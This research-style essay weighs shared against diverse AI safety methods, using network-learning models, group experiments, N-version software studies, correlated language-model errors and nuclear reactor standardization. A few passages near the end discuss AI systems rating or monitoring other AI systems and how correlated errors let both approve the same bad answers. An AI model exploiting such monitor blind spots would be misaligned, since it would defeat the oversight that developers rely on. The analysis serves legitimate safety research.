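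Suppose both of them get a disappointing result, which has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds. If all four researchers see both results, even the most hopeful one's estimate drops from 66 to 46 percent. Everyone then uses the old treatment, which yields no information about the new one. If the new treatment is in fact better, the group never finds out, and the chance of this happening is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56 percent and she would have run another trial.

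Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In one, the members formed a circle and each saw only the results of two neighbors. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. The third was a circle in which one member exchanged results with the whole group. The plain circle settled on the better option most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was by far the fastest. Because members of the plain circle saw only their neighbors' results, a run of bad luck discouraged only a few of them and the others kept testing, but good results also spread slowly. When Zollman examined every possible network of up to six people, he found the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

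### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman's result depends heavily on the numbers he chose. In his simulations, the known option succeeds 50 percent of the time and the better one 50.1 percent, and each member tries an option 1,000 times per round. The better option produces one extra success per 1,000 tries on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values, running at least 10,000 trials for each.

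With ten members, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage grew when members collected less data per round, because small samples mislead more often, and shrank in large groups. With 100 members and Zollman's original success rates, the circle found the better option in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 percent of runs, but the circle needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the fully connected group find the right option more often than the circle, but in most of the range they examined, the only difference was that the circle was slower.

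Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, in which scientists search for good solutions using different rules of thumb. Variety among the rules helped only when the problems were hard enough.

Frontier AI fits the hard region in some respects. It has few leading developers, and serious failures may be so rare that a developer's own record barely distinguishes a good method from a worse one. If one method fails once in 10,000 uses and another fails twice, a developer with 1,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures with the first and an 82 percent chance with the second. However, Zollman's trap also requires that information about a method stop arriving once everyone stops relying on it. AI developers can keep testing a method in the laboratory without releasing a product that depends on it.

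Secrecy is a poor way to stop a community from dropping a good option too soon. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it restricts the flow of data when good data are already scarce. They would rather have some researchers keep investigating an option that looks worse, or set a standard for how much evidence a community needs before it drops one. Zollman showed in 2010 that stubborn members can preserve variety much as sparse communication does. In the medical example, requiring one researcher to continue with the new treatment would have kept producing evidence while all four still shared every result.

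This argument supports deliberate diversity only as a way to keep alternatives under test until the evidence is good enough. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* calls this transient diversity, which lasts while a group is working toward agreement and then ends. Permanent diversity would keep some of the group using inferior methods after the group had learned which they were. The argument from independent failures, by contrast, supports diversity even if everyone knows which method is best.

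### Experiments with groups of people

People may not follow the fixed rules used in these simulations. Mason and Watts tested the idea in 2012 with 256 online experiments, in which groups of 16 players searched a desert map for hidden oil fields over 15 rounds. Eight different networks determined which other players' finds each player could see. The better-connected groups did better, even though Mason and Watts had designed the maps to reward exploration, which should have favored the poorly connected groups. They attributed the conflict with earlier simulations to a plausible but mistaken assumption about how people behave.

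Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found the opposite with a different task. They asked groups of six to develop a remedy for a virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, each with three levels. To go beyond the third level, a group had to combine discoveries from both paths. Each player had 72 trials. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, which makes 24 groups.

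In the fully connected groups, after every trial, players saw what all five others had made. Each partly connected group consisted of three pairs. Players saw only their partner's work, but from the 36th trial onward they occasionally visited another pair. The fully connected groups led at first. When one of their players discovered a useful ingredient, the others adopted it within two trials almost 70 percent of the time, so the whole group moved along one path and had little reason to start again on the other. These groups produced their best remedies after 35 trials on average. None of them completed both paths, whereas 58.3 percent of the partly connected groups did, and every group that completed both then combined them.

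Some partly connected groups also failed. In three of them, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so separation alone did not guarantee variety. Assigning the pairs to different paths could have prevented this, which is a point in favor of deliberate diversity over chance diversity.

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their findings and those of Mason and Watts to the different tasks. A player on the oil map could jump to any location, so a group stuck on a mediocre field could still find a better one in a single move. In Derex and Boyd's task, a group that had gone far along path A could not jump to the end of path B. Which task AI safety resembles depends on how its methods relate to each other. If developers only need to pick the best of several finished methods, AI safety is closer to the oil map, and sharing everything quickly should help. If the best protection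 will combine methods that each take years to mature, as in a stack of independent layers, developers who work on different methods may produce a combination that they would not reach if they all worked together. But the partly connected groups gained from their separate work only when the pairs met and could combine the two paths.

Derex, Perreault and Boyd (*Divide and conquer*, 2018) later concluded from a simulation that an intermediate degree of separation is best. In the virus experiment, players could adopt another pair's discovery without effort. Derex and Boyd caution that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups also lose skills and innovate more slowly. An AI developer with a handful of specialists in an unusual safety method could lose much of its knowledge of that method if two of them resigned.

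Group performance also depends on how members copy one another. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reports simulations that reproduce both results by changing only the rule members use to learn from one another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members adopt the solution that most others propose, and sparser groups do better when members copy the best performer. If AI developers mostly imitate the market leader, a slower spread of methods could therefore help them.

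*Impact of network structure on collective learning* supports this with a more realistic task, in which people built statistical models in a data science competition. Participants adopted a new solution only if it was better than their own. The sparsely connected groups won every trial, both on the best solution anyone found and on the average quality of all members' solutions.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models groups whose members can either copy one another's solutions or combine their different perspectives to find solutions that none of them would find alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same people working separately. When members mostly collaborated, highly connected groups did best. The most successful schedule over ten rounds was to collaborate first and copy later, which gave the fully connected group the benefits of wide exploration before everyone adopted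 the best result. Developers could follow such a schedule by helping with one another's methods during research and choosing a standard afterwards.

In all these experiments, players could see how well a solution scored. AI developers usually cannot see how well a competitor's safety method works, particularly against rare dangers. They may copy a method because a prominent company uses it, and fast copying would then spread the method without evidence that it works. This weakens the case for rapid standardization more than the case for pooling results.

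### Trying several designs before standardizing

Economists have studied the same problem in the choice of nuclear reactors, where each trial is expensive and takes years. In David and Rothwell's model in *Standardization, diversity and learning* (1996), an industry can first build several designs to learn which is best, and then build only that one. The early variety is an investment whose returns come from the later plants.

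The right length for the trial stage depends mainly on how much the chosen method will be used afterward. Suppose that one of two methods fails 1 percent of the time and the other 3 percent, but nobody knows which is which. The industry uses both equally, counts the failures, and then adopts the one with fewer, tossing a coin if they tie. The chance of picking the worse method is about 16 percent after 100 uses of each and about 4 percent after 300. The table gives the expected number of extra failures compared with using the better method from the start.

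| Total uses, including the trial | No trial, blind choice | 100 trial uses of each | 300 trial uses of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 33 | 13 |

With 1,000 uses in all, the shorter trial is better, because too few uses remain for a more accurate choice to make up for the extra trial uses of the worse method. With 10,000 uses, the longer trial is much better. The best length also depends on how much the methods differ. If the worse method failed 10 percent of the time, 100 uses of each would almost always identify it, and a longer trial would be wasteful. If it failed 1.1 percent of the time, telling the two apart would take a very long trial, but choosing wrongly would do little harm.

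If results from a trial of an AI safety method apply to only one generation of models, few future uses can benefit from them, which favors a short trial or none. A developer would then have to repeat the trial with each generation or look for evidence that still applies to newer models.

In the same calculation, if developers use different methods but nobody compares the results, half of all uses go to the worse method indefinitely. This produces as many extra failures as a single standard chosen blindly. In the additive case, diversity brings no benefit until somebody compares the results and acts on them. For this to work, developers must count failures in the same way, and a company whose method did badly must be willing to admit it and switch.

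Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied the model to China, which had not planned its variety of reactors as a way to learn. By 2000 China had three reactors in operation and eight under construction. Their suppliers came from China, France, Canada and Russia, partly because China had limited means of financing the plants. Rothwell argued that this could count as the first stage of an optimal program if China later settled on a single design and had a program for learning as much as possible from the differences. He suggested that China might run the plants under construction before committing to a standard.

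A decade later, China had not reached the second stage. Its policymakers wanted a standard reactor, but Ramana and Saikawa reported in *Choosing a Standard Reactor* (2011) that the country still had none. They attributed this to domestic politics and to competition among foreign suppliers, each of which wanted to keep its market share. A trial stage can thus give participants reasons to resist ending it. AI developers could also resist after years of building staff, software and a reputation around their own safety methods. An agreement to begin with several methods would be more credible if it specified in advance what evidence would end the trial and who would judge that evidence.

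### If a failed trial is fatal

All of these models assume that the group survives its mistakes. A dry well on the oil map wastes one round, a poor remedy loses points, and Zollman's researchers can run another trial even if they draw the wrong conclusion from the last one. Exploring is valuable because the group can use what it learns later, which it can't do if one failed trial ends in catastrophe.

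Developers who cannot tolerate a single failure can't learn which method is better by counting failures. In the two-method example, the shorter trial picks the better method most of the time only because it produces four failures on average, and the longer, more accurate trial produces twelve. These developers would have to rely on other evidence from the start, and using an inferior method as an experiment would add to the danger without a later gain to offset it.

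Pooled experience is also much less useful against catastrophic dangers, because repairing a method for everyone after one failure is worthless if that failure is the catastrophe. A clean record isn't reassuring enough either. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1 percent, and at that rate the next 3,000 uses would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. A limit of 0.1 percent is far too high for dangers of this size, and so is any other limit that developers could establish by counting uses without a failure.

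The answer changes if other developers can contain a failure. They can then learn from one company's disaster, and the models apply again, with more harm at stake in each trial. If nobody could contain the failure, developers have to explore where failure is survivable, such as in laboratory tests, simulated environments or less capable models. Zollman's argument for keeping several options under investigation still holds there, and so does the argument for pooling the results. But a method may work on a weak model and fail on a strong one, so even many safe trials may leave developers with little evidence about the system they most need to control.

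## Software experiments on one good version against several different ones

Software engineers can safely let a program fail thousands of times in simulation, so they have been able to measure how often separately built systems fail together and to compare several ordinary systems with one good one. Most of their experiments concern N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs to one specification. All the programs process the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. A fault in one program then does no harm as long as most of the others handle that input correctly.

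### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Proponents expected the technique to save money as well as prevent accidents. Algirdas Avizienis, who proposed it with Liming Chen in the 1970s, suggested that voting could make up for programs that had not gone through the usual checks. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports that someone else even proposed buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on the programs failing independently, which earlier experiments had either assumed or not been designed to test.

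Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student worked alone, under instructions not to discuss the project, and tested the program with 15 worked examples and any others they wrote. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every program.

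Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs on the same million random inputs, which they estimate correspond to about twenty years of operation. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, and eight failed on two of those. The test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. The excess was a hundred times the deviation that chance typically causes, large enough to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

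About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Separating the programmers geographically did not help much, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved both universities, some 3,000 miles apart. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

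The experiment does not show that diversity in software is useless, though many people have since cited it as proof of that. Popov and colleagues reanalyzed the results by pairing each Virginia program with each California one and counting a failure only if both were wrong. The average pair failed 64 times less often than the average program, but 30 times more often than it would have if the failures had been independent. Neither ratio can safely be applied to another project. If better methods made every program a hundred times more reliable, using the first ratio would give an estimate of one pair failure in ten million inputs, while using the second would give one in a billion.

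The benefit also depends on how long the system has to work. Pairing cut the risk by a factor of 64 for a single input, about 10 over 10,000 inputs, and 3.5 over an unlimited period. The last figure reflects that 78 percent of single programs would eventually fail, compared with 22 percent of pairs. The factor of 3.5 is the relevant one for a danger that must never occur in a system's lifetime.

### What the defenders objected to

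Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly complained that the students had not followed a proper process. Avizienis conjectured that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted, and Joseph doubted the programs' quality. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, whereas programs in one of Kelly's own experiments failed on 27 percent. They acknowledged that the test cases in Kelly's experiment, which also used students, may have been chosen to be difficult.

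The critics also pointed to a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote flight control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two programs can fail on the same input through entirely different mistakes. The UCLA team had published no figures on how often its programs failed together.

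Another objection was that a six-page specification left too little room for diversity, compared with 64 pages at UCLA. The reply was that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. The programs had to produce those results in a set order so that the system could compare them and repair a program that had gone wrong. These requirements made the programs easier to compare but also more alike. A shared test for AI developers could have the same effect if it covered how a safety method works as well as what the finished system does.

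Joseph also argued that when a majority of programs fail in different ways, the system gives no answer instead of a wrong one, and that this should not count as a failure. Knight and Leveson rejected this because a program that always shut down would then count as perfectly reliable. Who is right depends on the application. Swedish railways ran two signaling programs side by side near Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed, which is inconvenient but safe. An aircraft in flight can't safely stop most of its functions when its programs disagree.

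The exchange did not test the critics' conjecture that a better process would prevent shared faults, but later results support it only in part. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested 20 programs from four universities in a project led by NASA. The group, which included Kelly, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite later work by Cai and others in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced the number of joint failures. Careful development can therefore lower the correlation between failures, but a manager cannot assume that it has reached zero.

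### Three ordinary programs or one very good one

Knight and Leveson complained that only one of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with other uses of the same money, such as more testing or mathematical proof. Three programs cost roughly three times as much as one, so a team with that budget has to decide whether to write three ordinary programs or one excellent one.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that a vote among three ordinary programs would be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art program, even though the three programs' failures would be correlated. He also argued that voting would be cheaper in the long run, especially where failures are expensive, and he expected its advantage to grow as the individual programs improved.

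Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this with Knight and Leveson's programs. They computed the average failure rate of single programs and of all possible three-program votes, where a vote fails if at least two of its programs fail. To imitate a better development process, they then removed programs one at a time, worst first, and recalculated the averages after each removal. The table gives some of their results as failures per million inputs.

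| Programs removed | One program | Vote among three | Improvement from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 698 | 36.7 | 19 times |
| The worst one | 354 | 31.7 | 11 times |
| The worst 5 | 157 | 11.6 | 14 times |
| The worst 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 times |
| The worst 12 | 31.3 | 1.3 | 25 times |

When programs are drawn from all 27, a vote among three fails far less often than a single program. But a single program drawn from the best 15 fails 31.3 times per million, slightly less often than a vote among three drawn from all 27. (Knight and Leveson's published failure counts are a little higher in total, and with those the single program has to come from the best 14.) So a development process that reliably produced programs as good as the better half would have matched voting among three ordinary ones.

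This comparison relies on hindsight. Every program had passed its acceptance test, and nobody knew which were the worst until all of them had run a million tests. A team that triples its spending on one program can't be sure of getting one from the better half. After that much testing, the team could also have picked one of the six programs that never failed and used it alone instead of taking a vote.

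The last row also supports Hatton, since voting among the best 15 programs still cut failures by a factor of 25. Diversity helped when the programs were good, and the single program did better only when the vote had to include programs from the weaker half. An industry that requires different safety methods has the same disadvantage if the alternatives are clearly worse than the leading method.

In this dataset, the improvement from voting rises unevenly as the programs get better, roughly as Hatton expected. The pattern is nearly the opposite for the NASA programs. The experimenters ran them in six simulated conditions, some with failed sensors, so the same programs did well in some and badly in others. Voting cut failures by a factor of 64 in the condition where the average program failed 6,387 times per million inputs, and by a factor of 12 where it failed 28,928 times. In the other four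 conditions, where the programs were more reliable, the factor was between 2 and 5. It was lowest, at 2.1, where the average program failed only 38 times per million.

Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. A change in conditions is also not the same as a better development process. They claim only that the dependence between programs can rise or fall as the programs improve, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen. This is enough to refute the rule that several versions are always the better investment.

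Suppose a manager has money for three programs. If voting cuts failures by a factor of 19, as in one dataset, the manager should put the whole budget into one program only if tripling the effort would make it more than 19 times as reliable. If voting cuts failures by a factor of 2.1, as in the other, the threshold falls to 2.1 times. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, reports that the computer scientist Lui Sha analyzed the same choice in 2001 and concluded that a team should almost always build the single version.

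The choice between one good version and several different ones is hardest to settle for systems whose failure would do the most harm. US aviation authorities interpret their rule for critical aircraft systems as allowing no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at rates this low. AI developers worried about catastrophe are in a similar position. The benefit of voting among diverse methods may shrink or grow as those methods improve, and developers cannot run enough trials to find out which applies to them.

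### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Writing many programs used to be expensive, which was half the case against it. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little supervision, have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five such agents running 23 language models, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs.

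More than half of the programs (27) never failed. The others' failures overlapped heavily. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages or agents did not remove the overlap. There were 158 pairs of programs by different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

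Most of this came from one geometrical mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The published totals would match 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs.

Ron and colleagues still recommend the technique, because the average program failed 387 times per million inputs and the average vote among three programs failed 131 times. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average drops to about 173. If 18 programs do share the 419 failures, the published correlations imply that the worst program is one of them, and votes among the remaining 47 programs would fail about 123 times on average. Voting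 would then remove only about 29 percent of the failures.

The vote therefore protected very well against one unusually bad program but poorly against the shared mistake. A randomly chosen program had a 38 percent chance of containing that mistake, and a randomly chosen group of three had a 31 percent chance of having it in at least two programs, which is enough to defeat the vote.

More testing would have been an easy alternative to voting as protection against the bad program. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs has about a 12 percent chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. Finding the shared mistake in one program with 95 percent confidence would take about 7,200 tests, which is still trivial for software of this size. But this testing depends on a reference program to supply the right answers. Many of the dangers that worry AI developers have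 no such reference, which limits testing and makes protection against an unexpectedly bad method more valuable. Voting gave that protection here, since the worst of the 17,296 possible groups of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

All 11 of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests had no observed failures, while every other agent produced some programs that failed. A rule requiring each customer to use a different agent would have moved some customers from Codex to agents that made the shared mistake. Nobody could have known this before the tests, and the result covers one small task.

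Almeida and colleagues used 14 language models and three other small programming tasks, and also found that combining programs can improve reliability. They counted a pair of programs as successful if at least one was right. The size of the gain varied with the programming language and the settings used to generate the code, so it is also hard to predict for a new project.

### Different companies, the same mistakes

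The coding agents came from competing companies and still arrived at the same wrong formula. Other measurements suggest that this is normal for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, the two models chose the same wrong option considerably more often than the third of the time expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, regardless of who had built them. As competing models improve, replacing one with another may therefore reduce quality less but also add less independence.

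In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The study used older models, including GPT-4o, so the exact figure may be different for newer models.

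A standard formula shows what such a correlation costs. If *n* estimates have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that had to estimate rough quantities, which makes thirty estimates worth 1.65 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of additional models could raise the value above 1.7. Models of the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest, so choosing from different families would have gained little.

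A majority vote of many models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model was right 90.5 percent of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 percent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. Part of the best model's lead is hindsight, since someone would have to identify that model before using it instead of the vote.

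It is also hard to tell from the outside which models will fail independently. Tieman and Markou, whose compression measure did predict shared mistakes, also tried a more obvious measure, how much two models' answers differed in meaning. On its own, it was nearly useless for predicting shared mistakes. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared almost exactly as many mistakes as pairs whose answers differed least. A regulator who judged diversity by company names, or by how different the products seem, could easily approve an arrangement with the costs of diversity but little independence.

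These measurements of wrong answers apply most directly to safety methods in which one AI system rates or monitors another. Two developers who train their models on ratings from different companies' AI systems have nominally different methods, but if both raters approve of the same bad answers, both developers will train their models to give those answers. One developer may also have accepted a weaker rater just to be different.

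### Programs that vote and developers that act alone

In all the experiments with voting, the system compares the programs' outputs before acting on them. The Airbus A310 airliner used two different programs to control its wing flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could still land safely with backup procedures. Nothing compares the outputs of different AI developers' systems in this way. Each company's system answers its own users, and a competitor's better answer never replaces a bad one.

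Knight and Leveson's counts of joint failures let us calculate how much this matters. Suppose three developers each receive the same million inputs and use either copies of one program, chosen at random from the 27, or three different programs. The table gives the average number of inputs on which each kind of failure occurs.

| Arrangement | At least one fails | At least two fail | All three fail |
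|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one program | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Three different programs | 2,070 | 37 | 1 |

The case for N-version programming depends on the 37 in the middle column, which is the failure rate of the vote. For developers who act separately, the same three programs are about three times as dangerous as copies of one program if any single failure is enough to cause harm, and hundreds of times safer if harm occurs only when all three fail. If the harm from each failure adds up, the two arrangements are equally bad, with about 2,100 failures in total.

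A developer could restore the missing comparison by using a competitor's model to check its own model's actions before they take effect. The two models would then be layers of protection inside one system, like the two programs in the Airbus. The check would catch only mistakes that the models don't share, so it would help less if their errors were correlated, as they were in the vote of 15 models that did worse than the best of them.

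## The record of standardization in nuclear power and hospitals

The history of nuclear power is the closest thing to an experiment that assigns whole companies to shared or separate safety methods and follows them for decades. American utilities built almost every reactor to its own design, while France repeated a few designs many times. Both countries relied mainly on light water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling, so their plants worked on much the same principles.

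### Custom-built plants in the United States

In the 1970s, an American utility that wanted a nuclear plant chose one of four manufacturers for the reactor and one of about a dozen engineering firms for most of the rest, including the backup cooling and the control room. The utility and each firm had their own preferences. Builders typically began construction with about 15 percent of the design complete so that they could adapt to new safety rules. Even plants that companies meant to be identical often came out different.

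After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment whether more uniform plants would be safer. The office's report, *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* (1981), found that nearly all of the 72 licensed plants were one of a kind, which made problems harder to fix. During the accident, operators had reset the system that seals the reactor's containment building, which opened valves that should have stayed shut and let contaminated water flow into another building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then told every plant to look for the same fault. Some plants had it, and each of those needed its own repair. The commission's staff had to study every design separately, so the reviews took longer and were less thorough.

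The differences also left some plants with much weaker protection than others. The NRC assessed 33 backup systems that supply cooling water when the main supply fails, and found that their reliability varied widely. Among seven plants with reactors from one manufacturer, only one had backup pumps that started fully automatically.

Safety analysis did not carry over well from one plant to another either. A large federal study had analyzed in detail how accidents might unfold at two reactors. When the NRC had the same method applied to four more, the accident sequences that contributed most to the risk differed among plants. Few people had the skills for such work, so an industry with fewer designs could have examined each one more thoroughly.

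The Office of Technology Assessment expected similar gains in training. Operators practice emergencies on simulators, which are computer-driven copies of a control room. Manufacturers had trouble reproducing even the Three Mile Island accident on their own simulators. With fewer designs, more operators could share a simulator, and engineers could add a real accident from one plant to everyone's exercises. But a utility that already ran several different plants would gain little from adding one standard plant, because its staff would have one more type to learn.

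The Three Mile Island accident began like an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, but nobody had warned the other operators. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that standard designs would make it easier to judge which plants an incident concerned, but would not ensure that anyone passed the lesson on.

One group of utilities ordered identical plants in a project called SNUPPS. The NRC asked an average of about 150 questions per plant during licensing, compared with 700 for a custom design. The participants expected to save about 10 percent on construction. They also believed the plants would be safer but had no hard data to support this.

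The assessment found no clear demonstration that standardization had made reactors safer, and based its case on common sense and wide agreement within the industry. The US Navy had a good safety record with fairly standardized reactors, but its strong central control may explain the record just as well. A custom plant with excellent staff could also be safer than a standard plant with poor staff.

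### Faults shared by a whole design

The Office of Technology Assessment favored more uniformity but advised against a single national reactor design, partly because every plant might then contain the same undiscovered fault. Faults shared by smaller groups of plants had already been found. Many boiling water reactors have a pool that condenses escaping steam, and engineers had overlooked some of the forces that would act on it in an accident. The mistake affected 24 plants with one type of containment and 11 with another. Inspectors also found cracks in the water inlets of 18 of 21 similar reactors. Custom building had not prevented either problem, because plants that differed in many ways still had these parts in common.

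Utilities deliberately kept a mix of power plants for this reason. Several faults had shut down every reactor of one type, but the country had never lost most of its nuclear capacity at once. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this with what would happen if every American jumbo jet were a DC-10 and a defect in its engine mountings grounded them all.

A shared safety requirement can also overlook hazards. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the manufacturers had four basic designs for removing it, all of which met the federal criteria. Critics argued that the criteria concentrated on loss-of-coolant accidents and neglected other emergencies. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, operators had to remove the heat with equipment not designed as a safety system. West Germany added a separate, protected cooling system to its American-designed reactors.

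Plants with different reactor designs could still make the easiest improvements, which were to use the same terms, report incidents in the same way and train their staff to a common standard. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the industry could gain these benefits almost immediately, with little disruption.

### What repetition saved

Construction records measure the cost of diversity more precisely, though in money and time. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) analyzed 128 observations from the United States and France, counting each pair of French reactors as one observation because French accounts reported costs by pair. The paper estimated cost and building time together, because delays raise costs and a utility may also pay extra to finish sooner. To separate the two effects, it used expected growth in electricity demand, which gives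 a utility a reason to hurry but should not otherwise change what a reactor costs to build.

The measure of uniformity is the sum of the squares of each model's share of the reactors under construction in a country. It is 1 if all the reactors are the same model and 0.25 if four models have equal shares. It averaged 0.15 in the United States, equivalent to six or seven models with equal shares, and 0.47 in France, equivalent to about two.

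They estimate that moving from the American average to the French one would shorten construction by about 17 percent. In a larger sample covering six countries, the reduction is between 9 and 14 percent. Faster construction would lower costs by about 30 percent in their main model, or 18 percent in a version that also accounts for patents. But the estimated direct effect of uniformity is to raise costs. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the net saving could be much smaller.

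Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that experience significantly reduced reactor costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. They put the saving on the second reactor at 12.4 percent, but they seem to have used a formula that is accurate only for small changes. The correct calculation for a doubling of experience gives about 8 percent. Neither a firm's experience with other models nor other firms' experience with the same model significantly reduced costs, and construction took longer as a firm accumulated experience with other models.

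That last result counts against the argument that AI developers would learn faster by sharing a method. Five companies using one method resemble five firms building one reactor model, and the reactor firms gained little from each other's experience. A construction crew's skill is hard to pass to a competitor, but a short written warning about a cracked pipe or a successful attack on an AI model is easier to share.

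### Why French costs rose anyway

France's costs rose despite this repetition. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimated that the last four reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the earliest ones, after inflation. Grubler had no accounts for individual reactors, so he divided the yearly spending of EDF, the national utility, among the reactors under construction. The later accounts used by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel show a smaller rise, from about 920 euros per kilowatt for a pair completed in 1980 to 2,200 for a pair completed in 2000. Grubler's method therefore probably overstated the increase, but costs still more than doubled.

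During the program, France gradually moved away from the American design it had started with. Grubler's figures show that construction slowed over the same period.

| French reactor series | Number built | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|
| 900 megawatts, design licensed from Westinghouse | 34 | 63 to 67 months |
| P4, 1,300 megawatts, also licensed from Westinghouse | 8 | 78 months |
| P′4, a more French version of the P4 | 12 | 90 months |
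| N4, a new French design | 4 | 126 months |

Grubler blames the higher costs mainly on the N4, a reactor design so new that earlier experience was of little use. He also blames the move to larger reactors and the slower construction schedules, which kept skilled workers employed after France had ordered too many plants. He doubts that safety improvements explain much of the increase. By this account, costs rose partly because France gave up the advantages of standardization.

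The N4 cannot explain all of the rise in French costs. Grubler estimates that costs were already rising by about 5 percent a year between 1974 and 1984, before most of the spending on that design. American costs rose far more, from about 600 euros per kilowatt for a reactor completed in 1972 to 8,500 for one completed in 1989. Repeating designs may have slowed the increase in France, but it did not prevent it.

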